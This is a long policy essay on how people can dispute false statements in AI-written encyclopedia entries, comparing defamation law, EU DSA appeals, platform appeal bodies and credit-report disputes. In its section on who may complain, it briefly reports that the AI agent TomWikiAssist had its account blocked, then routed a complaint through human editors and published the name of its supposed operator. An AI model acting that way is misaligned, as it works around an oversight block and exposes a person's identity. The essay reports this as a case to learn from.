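In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed that a company should have to act once someone notifies it that its model produces a specific false statement about them. The company would have to take reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating the statement. If it did nothing, a court could treat later repetitions as knowing or reckless, and even a public figure could sue. Volokh argues that Section 230 does not bar such claims, because the company's own program created the statement. He would also let private figures sue over negligent design without first notifying the company if they could prove a financial loss.

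One objection to liability after a complaint is that people will also complain about true statements, and a company will block those statements to avoid the expense of checking them. A federal appeals court used this argument in 1997 when it held that Section 230 protects a service from liability for its users' posts even after a complaint. The risk is real, but newspapers face it too, and an operator that publishes its own text has less reason to expect special treatment than one that hosts millions of strangers' posts. Requiring complainants to identify the sentence and supply evidence would also reduce baseless demands.

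Another objection is technical. A chatbot can express the same falsehood in many ways, so a narrow filter will miss some of them. Blocking the person's name, the option OpenAI described to Schrems, removes too much. This objection applies less to an encyclopedia, because its operator can edit the stored sentence.

The proposal offers no remedy for harm that occurs before the first complaint, except to private claimants who can prove negligence and a loss. Wolf River's customers had already cancelled when the company discovered why. A duty to act on notice works best when subjects find errors early, which is more likely if the operator tells them that it has published an entry about them.

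### Lawsuits as a way to correct entries

Few people can afford to sue an AI company in the United States, where each side usually pays its own lawyers. Walters spent about two years on his case and lost. Starbuck needed nine months just to get past Google's first motion. Wolf River, the smaller of the two American companies in its dispute, still has 200 employees, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* (2025). PPC Land counted at least six American lawsuits over AI defamation in the two years before its report, far fewer than the number of corrections readers suggested to Grokipedia in an average week, even during its freeze.

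Bringing a claim is quicker and cheaper in Germany. Campact got its injunction less than seven weeks after Grok's post. The court valued the dispute at €10,000, which limits the fees, and ordered xAI to pay the costs. But such an injunction is provisional, and a claimant who loses may have to pay the other side's costs.

Most errors in an encyclopedia would never support a defamation suit in either country. A wrong opening date for a museum harms nobody's reputation, and neither does a flattering falsehood such as the award Grokipedia invented for Adair. American law generally does not allow families to sue over statements about the dead. A slanted entry usually can't support a suit either, if each fact in it is right.

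Lawsuits can lead to corrections. After the Munich publishers complained, new overviews warned readers not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company of a similar kind. Such a warning is better than silence because people who had seen the accusation could learn that it was wrong. Google attributed the change to a machine-learning revision, so it is unclear how much the complaint contributed. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over a summary that falsely called him a sex offender and, he alleges, cost him a concert (OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026)). That summary no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal.

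However, the law mostly encourages operators to delete claims rather than correct them. The German orders prohibit false claims but do not require the company to publish accurate ones, and American courts usually award money instead of ordering a correction. Someone falsely accused of a crime often wants only deletion. Deletion is a worse outcome when a wealthy subject threatens to sue over a true paragraph. The operator would have to pay someone to verify the paragraph and perhaps defend it in court, while removing it costs almost nothing and few readers will notice its absence.

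## Appeals at online platforms and credit bureaus

Social media platforms and American credit bureaus handle millions of disputes a year, largely by machine, and the law requires them to respond. Most people who appeal to a platform want a post or account restored. Disputing a credit report is much closer to disputing an encyclopedia entry, because the person wants a company to correct what it tells others about them.

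### From a notice to an outside review

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 16 requires every hosting service, meaning one that stores information at its users' request, to provide an electronic way to report illegal content. Suppose a Facebook user in Ghent falsely posts that a local restaurant owner has a conviction for poisoning customers. To request its removal, the owner gives the exact address of the post, explains why it is illegal, adds her name and email address, and declares in good faith that her notice is accurate.

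Facebook must confirm that it has received the notice, decide carefully and objectively, and tell the owner its decision. Facebook may automate the decision, but it has to tell her if it does. The notice also puts Facebook at legal risk. The DSA generally shields a host from liability for posts it does not know are illegal, and a notice gives it that knowledge if a diligent company could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

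If Facebook removes the post, Article 17 requires it to send the person who wrote it a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or Facebook rule that the post broke, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission manages.

Under Article 20 of the DSA, whoever loses the first decision can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, including the restaurant owner if Facebook leaves the post up. The first decision may be fully automated, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make these "solely on the basis of automated means". On Grokipedia, by contrast, the same model reviews a rejected suggestion when a reader resubmits it. The DSA does not specify how closely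 staff must look at each case, so a platform might try to comply by having one employee routinely approve a machine's proposals.

Article 21 lets either side of the Ghent dispute take Facebook's decision to an out-of-court body. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years. A body must be independent of platforms and users, know the subject, and not tie its members' pay to the outcome. It normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the users' reasonable expenses. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to carry out the body's decision. Users can also go to court at any stage.

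The DSA exempts small companies from Articles 20 and 21, unless their platforms are very large. It also requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a while.

### Millions of appeals and many missing files

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms and conditions, not because someone had reported illegal content.

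Few of these disputes go any further. In the same six months, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, has since grown quickly. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information to proceed. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

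In 72% of those decisions, nobody at the centre reviewed the disputed content. The centre asks the platform for the content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it did review the content. Adding the default decisions would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but most of those successes came about because the platform didn't send the content. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* gives a figure that also includes default decisions, reporting that the centre overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 rulings.

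Courts also rule against defendants who do not turn up, but they can enforce their judgments, whereas a platform that ignores the centre loses very little. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes told the centre they could not find the content, while a YouTube spokesperson said in October 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data (The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*). YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share data, and the centre has received the first content.

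Winning after a full review does not guarantee that the platform will act either. Three campaign groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, mostly over hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre sided with them in 68% of these cases but knows of only a few in which the platform then acted. Platforms do comply in some cases. TikTok, for example, told the centre it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended.

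The centre's rulings on misinformation are the most similar to disputes over encyclopedia entries. It reviewed 310 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as misinformation, and overturned 31% of those decisions, compared with 70% for hate speech. The other posts may still have been false, because the centre asks whether a platform followed its own policies, and those policies prohibit only some false claims. An outside reviewer could do more for the subject of an encyclopedia entry if the operator had a written rule that entries must be accurate.

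### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who have been wronged usually have more reason to appeal, so a platform that reverses 30% of appealed decisions has not necessarily made mistakes in 30% of all its decisions.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, and 50,000 of those removals (5%) are mistakes. Users appeal one in five of the mistaken removals and one in a hundred of the 950,000 correct ones, which makes 10,000 appeals against mistaken removals and 9,500 against correct ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse only the 10,000 mistaken removals, so the reversal rate would be 51%, about ten times the error rate.

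The reversal rate can also understate the error rate. If a tedious appeal form makes most wronged people give up while a few stubborn rule-breakers persist, the reversal rate could fall below 5%. The two rates match only if both groups are equally likely to appeal and the reviewer makes no mistakes. A platform could therefore lower its reversal rate by discouraging good appeals, without making better decisions.

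The centre's figures vary with who complains. It ruled for digiQ, the Slovak online safety group, in 84% of the disputes where it saw the content. digiQ can select clear violations, so we can infer little from its success rate about the posts it did not report. Many other users may not know that they can appeal to an outside body. In its first report the centre called such bodies Europe's best-kept secret, and it still complains that platforms do too little to tell users about them.

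If the reviewers were right, the platforms made at least as many mistakes as the almost 50 million decisions they reversed on appeal. Estimating the total would require rechecking a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody challenged. Likewise, a reference work's publisher who cites how few complaints it upholds as evidence of accuracy would need to check a random sample of all entries.

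### The Oversight Board and Content ID

Meta's Oversight Board takes few cases and explains each one at length. Meta set it up in 2020 as a panel of outside experts and funds it through a trust, which also gave Appeals Centre Europe its startup grant. Users who have lost an appeal within Meta can ask the board to take their case. In 2023 the board received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions.

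Meta must carry out the board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but can reject them. The board gives most people who appeal no remedy, but a single case can expose a fault that affects thousands of others. A similar panel for an encyclopedia could take one merged biography and examine why the model keeps combining people with the same name. Because the board deliberately picks difficult and important cases, its reversal rate is an even worse guide to Meta's errors than the figures above.

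YouTube's Content ID system looks for copyrighted material by comparing every upload with reference copies that copyright owners, such as record companies and film studios, provide. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the video, and the copyright owner can block the video, take its advertising income or just track its audience. YouTube reported about 2.2 billion such claims for 2024, nearly all of them automatic.

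A YouTube uploader who thinks a claim is wrong, perhaps because the video quotes a few seconds of a song in a review, can dispute it. The company that made the claim then has 30 days to release or uphold it, and the claim lapses if the company doesn't reply. If the company upholds it, the uploader can appeal, and the same company has seven days to respond. To keep the video blocked after that, the company has to send a formal request for removal. The uploader can answer with a legal notice, and the company must then go to court to keep the video down. YouTube usually holds the video's income until the dispute ends.

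In the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed about 0.5% of copyright claims and won 60% of those disputes, according to YouTube's first copyright transparency report. The undisputed claims were not necessarily right, because some uploaders may have accepted a bad claim for fear that a failed appeal would lead to a copyright strike, a penalty that can eventually result in the loss of their channel.

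Content ID has a serious flaw, because the company that gains from a claim is the first to judge any dispute over it. But that company loses the claim if it doesn't respond, and must eventually sue if it wants to maintain the claim. During Grokipedia's freeze, by contrast, disputed text stayed up when no one responded.

### Applying platform appeals to an encyclopedia

Platform appeals mainly protect people from having their own words removed. A person who disputes an encyclopedia entry usually did not write it and wants someone else to change it. The restaurant owner in Ghent is in a similar position, and the DSA lets her appeal if Facebook rejects her notice. She still has an advantage over the subject of an entry, because Facebook did not write the post and has little reason to defend it.

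The DSA's definitions largely exclude machine-written entries. A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of" its users, and an online platform is a hosting service that also makes it public. Grok writes most of Grokipedia's text for xAI, so users did not provide it. The Munich court relied on a similar distinction when it denied Google the DSA's protection for hosts. An operator that writes its own text may therefore face more liability than a platform but have no duty to offer an appeal.

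Readers' suggestions to Grokipedia are different, because users write them and the site displays them publicly. One could argue that the suggestion queue is itself a small online platform. xAI could reply that the DSA exempts the queue because it is only a minor feature of another service. Even if the queue counted as a platform, that would help readers whose suggestions xAI had hidden for breaking its rules more than readers whose suggestions Grok had rejected as untrue.

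The remedies also suit factual errors poorly. A platform normally chooses between keeping a post and restricting it, but a wrong opening date in an entry needs to be corrected. An Article 16 notice must allege illegality, and a wrong date is rarely illegal. An operator could still adopt the DSA's procedure voluntarily. It could give reasons that disclose the use of a model, have staff examine appeals, and pay an independent body to hear the remaining disputes. It would also have to promise to carry out that body's decisions, since the centre's experience shows that non-binding rulings may achieve little.

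### What ChatGPT's designation covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first time it had put an AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

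OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, including risks to fundamental rights and elections. It must also undergo an independent audit every year and set up a separate compliance team, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks.

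It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many answers involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission does not seem to have separated the product's functions. They suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, but consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately.

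Articles 20 and 21 apply to providers of online platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the designation does not make it subject to either article. The same day, the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users share content with the public. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, could not use either article to appeal against that story.

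Part of ChatGPT may still be an online platform. Paying users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that use instructions and documents the user provides, and publish them for others. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that public custom GPTs meet the definition of an online platform, because users supply the material and anyone registered with ChatGPT can find it. They accept that the model's answers do not count as hosted content. On their reading, people whose custom GPTs OpenAI has removed could probably rely on Articles 20 and 21, and so could people who have reported illegal ones.

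OpenAI seems to accept some of the duties of a platform. Its DSA transparency report for 2025 cites Article 24(1), which applies only to platforms. OpenAI also lets people appeal when it has acted against their own content or activity (OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*). Its help page on the DSA links to an Article 16 form for reporting illegal content but doesn't mention Article 20 or Article 21.

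The campaign group CCDH tested OpenAI's reporting form with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the group's 20 reports (CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The test was small, and the reports were about harmful content, which is not always illegal. But Article 16 requires at least a confirmation of receipt when a notice concerns hosted content, and sending one automatically takes almost no effort.

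Grokipedia had an estimated 6.7 million visits worldwide in June 2026, which puts it far below the threshold for designation. Even if it grew enough, the Commission would first have to classify it as a search engine or a platform, and it fits neither definition well.

### How a credit-report dispute works

The three large American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on more than 200 million people. Lenders tell the bureaus who has borrowed money and whether the borrowers are repaying it, and the bureaus sell reports on those people to landlords, employers and other lenders. As with an encyclopedia entry, the person described did not write the file and may not know what it contains. The bureaus' main customers are the companies that supply and buy the data.

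Suppose a woman finds on her credit report a car loan that belongs to someone else with the same name. Bureaus call this a mixed file, and it is similar to the Grokipedia entry that merged two Bill Adairs. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that Congress has since strengthened, she can dispute the loan with the bureau for free. The bureau must then conduct a reasonable "reinvestigation", normally within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more days if she sends further information during that period.

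When a consumer disputes an item in her credit report, the bureau has five business days to notify the lender and pass on all the relevant information she has provided. The lender must investigate and report back. If the item proves inaccurate or incomplete, or the bureau cannot verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. The bureau must also send her the result in writing. It can refuse to investigate a frivolous dispute, such as one without enough information to look into, but it must explain why.

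The credit bureaus' dispute procedure is better on paper than Grokipedia's or Wikipedia's because it sets a deadline, requires a written answer, and treats doubt about a disputed item as a reason not to keep it. Its weakness is how the bureaus investigate.

Most disputes pass through e-OSCAR, an electronic exchange the bureaus created to communicate with lenders. A clerk or a program turns the woman's letter into one or two short codes, such as the one for "not his/hers", sometimes with a line of text. The lender compares the details in the message with its own records and returns another code. If the lender confirms the loan, the bureau usually leaves it in her file.

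For years, the lender often saw little more than the codes. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus, reported that the bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to lenders but generally did not forward the documents people had mailed in. The bureaus upgraded e-OSCAR the following year to carry attachments. A lender can now see the woman's driving licence and proof of address if the bureau forwards them and someone at the lender opens the file.

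### Asking the source whether it was right

A case decided in 1997 shows how such an exchange can confirm an error. Someone obtained credit cards in the name of Jennifer Cushman, a student, and didn't pay the bills. When Cushman disputed the debts, TransUnion's clerks asked the card companies whether the details in her file matched their records. They matched because the impostor had used her details, so TransUnion kept the debts in her report. A federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to do more than repeat what its sources tell it, depending on whether it has reason to doubt them and how much a further check would cost.

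The card companies' replies accurately described their records but were not evidence that Cushman had opened the accounts, which was the only thing in dispute. Faster software would not have corrected the error. TransUnion could have learned more from a signature on an application or the address where the cards had been sent.

A machine-written encyclopedia can make this mistake too. If a reader disputes a claim and the reviewer reopens the page the entry cites, it will find the claim there and may reject the complaint. Rereading the testimony to Congress, for example, would have seemed to confirm the false claim in Renée DiResta's entry. The risk is similar if a model answers from weights that contain the error or consults a website that copied the entry.

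Checking the cited source would still expose a citation that does not support its sentence, and often a fabrication, because the claim is not in the source. When the source itself is wrong, the reviewer needs evidence with a different origin. A correction channel should therefore record which documents a reviewer consulted and whether any were independent of the disputed source.

### Errors, penalties and the right to add a statement

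The best-known measurement of errors in credit reports, a study the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to Congress in 2012, avoids the bias in reversal rates because it did not rely on people to complain. The FTC recruited 1,001 people and had an expert help them review their reports from all three bureaus, so the study could find errors they might never have noticed. Of these participants, 26% identified at least one potentially important error. After they disputed the errors, 21% of all participants had at least one report changed, and 13% saw a credit score change. For about 5%, the score improved enough that they might get a loan on better terms.

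These figures are out of date because the bureaus have since changed their procedures. They also depend partly on the dispute process, in which a bureau may delete a true item because the lender did not reply, or keep a false one because the lender confirmed it. For its 2015 follow-up, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Of these, 84 still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up.

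Regulators have more recently found failures like those Cushman met. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million. It found that Equifax, which was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, had ignored evidence people sent in, given them confusing results and let deleted errors return to their files. The penalty came to less than two dollars per dispute Equifax received in a year, so it may have cost Equifax no more than careful investigations would have.

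The CFPB also sued Experian that month, alleging that it ran "sham investigations". According to the complaint, Experian failed to pass on all the relevant information to lenders and accepted their answers even when these were improbable or contradicted by other evidence. These allegations describe the same weakness that the appeals court had identified 28 years earlier. The law's 30-day deadline is much easier to enforce than its requirement of a reasonable investigation, because a regulator can check the deadline from timestamps but has to read the files to judge an investigation's quality.

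If the woman in Denver loses, she can still have the bureau add a short statement to her file explaining why she disputes the loan. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Future reports that contain the loan must note the dispute and include her statement or a clear summary. The statement does little when a lender decides by credit score, because the usual formulas do not include it. A similar statement could work better in an encyclopedia, where readers would see the subject's denial next to the disputed claim.

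## Who should be able to dispute an entry

Standing is the right to bring a complaint and have it decided. Courts and data protection regulators normally hear complaints only from the person or company a statement is about, while Wikipedia and Grokipedia take corrections from almost anyone. The two reasons to give someone standing are that the entry harms them and that they can help correct it.

### Harm and accuracy

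The argument from harm is that the operator owes the subject of an entry an answer, even if hardly anyone reads the entry, because it has published statements about someone who never asked for them and may lose work or friends if they are false. British broadcasting law takes this approach. Under the *Broadcasting Act 1996*, the communications regulator Ofcom can normally consider a complaint of unfair treatment only from the person affected or someone they have authorised. IPSO, a British press regulator, has a similar rule for complaints about privacy, harassment and grief. Johnson, in *Understanding third-party complaints*, explains that a stranger cannot say how an article has affected its subject or judge whether an apology is enough.

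The main objection to letting only affected people dispute an entry is that many errors harm nobody who might complain. Under that rule, nobody could dispute the Mejia power station's commissioning date, and only Adair could dispute the award that Grokipedia invented for him, which a less scrupulous person would have left in place. Even Ofcom, which normally requires a complaint from the person affected, may consider unfair treatment without one in exceptional circumstances.

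The accuracy argument for letting anyone dispute an entry is that a reference work exists to be correct, and a good source is equally good whoever sends it. IPSO takes this approach to factual errors, letting anyone complain about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact. Most complainants are ordinary members of the public, according to Moseley's *Explaining third party complaints*. IPSO has investigated complaints about climate change, benefit payments and whether jackals are coming to the UK.

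An operator that cared only about its overall accuracy would have a reason to read evidence, but not to treat the sender fairly afterwards. It would assign its reviewers to popular entries, where an hour's work benefits the most readers. It could leave a false accusation in an entry that ten people read each year, and the accused person would have no special claim to its attention.

The two arguments are compatible because they support different rights. Concern for accuracy justifies reading evidence from anyone, while concern about harm justifies giving the person affected a decision, an explanation and an appeal, and warning readers while the dispute lasts.

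### What each complainant knows and might abuse

Living subjects know things about themselves that no published source records, such as whether they have ever married. They may also want to remove true but embarrassing facts, which is why Wikipedia discourages people from editing their own articles. An operator can guard against this by checking the evidence they submit. Because errors in an entry harm its subject, living subjects have the strongest claim to all four rights: a hearing, reasons, an appeal and a notice on the disputed text.

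Relatives know dates, names and family events. The singer Feist's family could say immediately whether Grokipedia had the right date for her father's death, while a stranger would have to check the citation. Relatives may also want to protect a dead person's reputation, or may disagree with one another about it.

The rights to rectification and to sue for defamation generally end when the subject dies, but the *Broadcasting Act* lets family members and others with a close connection complain on a dead person's behalf. After one such complaint, Ofcom ruled that BBC footage of the dying journalist Lyra McKee was highly intrusive. These complaints are rare, according to Simkins' *BBC footage of dying journalist Lyra McKee ruled highly intrusive*. Ofcom normally considers them only if the broadcast took place within five years of the death. That limit would work badly for an encyclopedia, because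 a model can add a new falsehood to an entry decades after the subject dies.

Companies know their own accounts, products and history, and some can pay people to improve how they look. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that consultants working for Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had secretly removed criticism from Wikipedia's article on AGRA, an African farming initiative backed by the Gates Foundation. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* quotes the Bureau as describing a network of 26 accounts controlled by one person. A researcher says in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that such small changes are hard to notice and hard to undo once other people have repeated them.

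A false accusation can ruin a small firm, as Wolf River's lost contracts suggest. Companies should therefore be able to appeal a specific damaging claim, but they should not get a warning notice on every paragraph they dislike, because a large company could afford to keep them all in dispute permanently.

Governments know their own laws, statistics and office-holders. Benin's government could have told xAI who the country's president was. But governments also have the most power to punish an operator that refuses them, and some hire the same PR firms as companies do. The Bureau's allegations against Portland include burying critical reporting about Qatar before the 2022 World Cup, according to Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry*. A government can easily publish its own reply, so the operator only has to read its evidence and answer in public.

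Experts can recognise an entry that relies on abandoned research, or one that states the facts correctly but with the wrong emphasis. Some will use disputes to promote their own work or disparage a rival's. Ordinary readers notice contradictions, dead links and mistakes about their home town, and a few will send spam. An expert or reader loses little if the operator wrongly rejects a correction, and can try again with a better source, so a short explanation is usually enough.

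An entry may also describe a whole group, such as a religious minority or people with a particular illness. Members know when a description repeats an old prejudice, but it may not harm any one of them enough to make complaining worthwhile. Open Rights Group's *Representative actions under the UK GDPR* argues that privacy harms can likewise be small for each person but substantial for society. IPSO accepts complaints from representative groups if the alleged breach is significant and there is a substantial public interest. It investigated a column about the Duchess of Sussex in The Sun after complaints from the Fawcett Society and the WILDE Foundation, which campaign for women and girls. A self-appointed spokesperson may claim to represent people who disagree with them. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring representative groups to be non-profit and to show that they have members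 or a record of work in the field.

A software agent can compare thousands of citations with their sources, but it can also send thousands of bad complaints, and it has no reputation to protect. TomWikiAssist, the agent that wrote Wikipedia articles in March 2026, posted a complaint about the editors who investigated it. It accused one of them of using a slur and of posting a string of text designed to shut the agent down. An editor had blocked its account, so it asked human editors to take the complaint to the proper noticeboard. It also published the name of the person supposedly running it, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing identities, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

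Some editors suspected that a human was pretending to be the agent. An operator can avoid settling such questions by not letting agents dispute entries in their own right. An agent could still submit a complaint for someone who has registered privately and takes responsibility for it, and that person's rights would apply. The operator's own model doesn't need the right to dispute entries either. If it finds errors, as Grok did when it made most of Grokipedia's suggestions, the operator should keep its reports out of the queue where people are waiting.

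### Four hard cases

A politician who asks the operator to remove an accurate report of his conviction for taking a bribe should have standing, because the operator cannot know that the complaint is baseless until it has looked into it. But standing entitles him only to a decision and reasons. In 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator dismissed complaints from people who wanted articles about themselves erased or removed from search results, finding that the public interest or freedom of expression outweighed their claims. Many of the articles were newspaper reports of criminal convictions. The politician may care more about the warning notice, which could cast doubt on the conviction until after an election. If the claim is well sourced, he should therefore get a notice only if he produces some evidence against it, such as an appeal court's judgment.

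He might instead accept the facts but argue that they give a false impression. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a complaint of this kind about a report that said a child had "multiple carers". The complainant feared that people would think they had left the child with many people, when the carers were medical professionals. The regulator decided that the phrase was accurate and refused to have it changed. An encyclopedia can be more generous, since adding "medical" would have prevented the misunderstanding without removing anything.

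A government that disputes a border knows what it claims, but that doesn't make the claim right. It has a good case if the entry misstates its position or omits a treaty. If it wants the entry to treat its claim as settled, the neighbouring state and the people who live in the disputed area have just as much right to be heard. Giving governments special rights would also force the operator to decide which governments to recognise, so it is easier to treat them like any other reader with evidence. Air Mail cites an allegation that Portland's subcontractors promoted one side of Libya's divided government over the other on Wikipedia. If both sides had written to an encyclopedia that gave governments special rights, each as "the government of Libya", the operator would have had to take a position on the conflict before it read either complaint.

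A scholar who objects to a summary of her theory is the best source on what she meant. Johnson notes that when an alleged inaccuracy concerns someone's views, IPSO may be unable to investigate without that person. But the scholar has no special authority on whether the theory is true or how other researchers received it, and she might prefer a summary without the criticisms. She may also have changed her mind since publishing it. If the entry summarises her 1998 book, the book is better evidence than her memory of it, and a student who has read it carefully could make the same correction.

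Disputes are hardest for people about whom little or nothing else is public. If an entry falsely says that a retired bus driver went bankrupt, he has no newspaper profile to cite, and nobody else is likely to notice the error. He needs every right the dispute channel offers, including the right to ask the operator to delete the whole entry. If the operator can't confirm the entry without his private papers, the operator had no sound basis for publishing it.

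Complaints from other people about such a person's entry need more care. A neighbour might write in to correct the bus driver's religion or add the cause of his wife's death. IPSO considers whether it is appropriate to discuss such a matter and publish findings about it without the person's knowledge. An operator could remove the disputed sentence and keep the details out of its public log.

### Thirteen users on Grokipedia

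When anyone can dispute an entry, a few people can end up submitting a large share of the disputes. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 users had made nearly 40,000 of the suggestions in their Grokipedia sample, or 42.6% of those made by people. More than half of all contributors had made only one. The most active user had submitted over 8,000 suggestions on 4,000 pages. If those pages were all in the sample, that user had tried to change about one in nine of the sample's pages.

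These 13 people suggested a large share of the changes that Grok reviewed. Volunteer projects often depend on a few very active people, and these 13 may have helped Grokipedia a great deal, but we can't tell from the number of suggestions alone. Hadad and colleagues found that early contributors favoured Musk, his companies and long-running controversies, so heavy activity doesn't guarantee that anyone will check an obscure person's entry.

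When a few people submit most of the suggestions, it matters most if decisions are slow. Suppose reviewers can decide 100 suggestions a day in order of arrival, and an enthusiast submits 1,000 one evening. A woman who reports a false criminal record in her entry the next morning will wait ten days. If each account could have only 20 undecided suggestions at a time, she would get an answer that day. The limit would hinder the enthusiast little, because he could submit another suggestion whenever reviewers decided one of his 20. A separate queue for people described in entries would protect her even if many enthusiasts submitted suggestions at once.

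### Identity checks and anonymity

One reason to check identities is that someone who opens 26 accounts can easily avoid a limit on each one. Another is that if a subject's word can change an entry, as Yassin's apparently did, so can a successful impersonator's.

But identity checks also deter people with good evidence. An employee who knows that her company's entry leaves out a fatal accident may stay silent if she has to give her name. Someone who has moved to escape a violent former partner would have to send identity documents to a company that has already published false information about them, and trust it to keep those documents safe.

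The operator can limit identity checks to cases where a right depends on who the person is. A reader who supports a dispute with a link to a court judgment can stay anonymous, because a reviewer can read the judgment. A person who claims the rights of an entry's subject has to show that they are the subject, but an email from a work address listed on their employer's website may be enough. The operator can then use a pseudonym for them in its edit log and delete the proof once the dispute is over.

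Even strict checks would not stop a public relations firm from paying 26 real people to complain in their own names, so complainants should also have to declare whether anyone is paying them. Some will lie, but the rule lets the operator withdraw their privileges if it finds out.

### Complaints written with AI

AI makes it much easier to write a complaint, and many people who complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in 2025 used it. Of the 16,160 new cases that year, which include requests for advice, only 3,385 went on to complaint handling. The regulator warns that AI-generated complaints are often "inaccurate or invalid", which can make it harder for people to exercise their rights. In June 2026 the commissioners advised people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

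Some of the extra complaints go to the wrong place. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees only the EU's own institutions, yet its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 2,725 complaints outside its remit, compared with 555 in 2024. The report links the increase to automated and AI tools that misdirect people. Other complaints are dishonest. The *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, describes continued abuse of copyright takedown notices and says that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit the rules.

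Valid complaints have increased too. The Irish regulator took 27% more complaints into complaint handling in 2025, and the EDPS could accept 23% more. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, rose by 54%, while inquiries rose by 19%, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). AI may not have caused all of this growth, but The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* reports that some people learned of the Ombudsman from AI tools and used them to draft their complaints. Someone who writes poorly, or in a second language, might never have complained without that help.

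An operator that rejected every complaint written with AI would turn away people with real grievances, and it would look absurd if a model had written its own entries. It would do better to control the format of complaints, for example by requiring complainants to select the disputed sentence, state what is wrong in 100 words and attach the evidence. Reviewers would then not have to read ten pages of invented case law. Attaching a complaint form to each entry would also prevent most misdirected complaints.

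### A graded scheme

Under a graded scheme, anyone may submit evidence, but people affected by an entry can demand a fuller response. The table shows one such scheme.

| Complainant | Reasons for the decision | Appeal | Notice on the text meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living subject | Full | Yes | Yes, if the claim is poorly sourced or there is evidence against it |
| Close relative of a dead subject | Full | Yes | For serious accusations, on the same conditions |
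| Company | Full | For damaging factual claims | For serious accusations, on the same conditions |
| Body representing a group | Full | If the error is significant | No |
| Government | Full and public | Only against removal of sourced text | No |
| Expert or ordinary reader | Short | Only against removal of sourced text | No |
| Software agent | As for the person it represents | As for that person | As for that person |

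A scholar or official whom the entry itself describes counts as a living subject for the passages about them.

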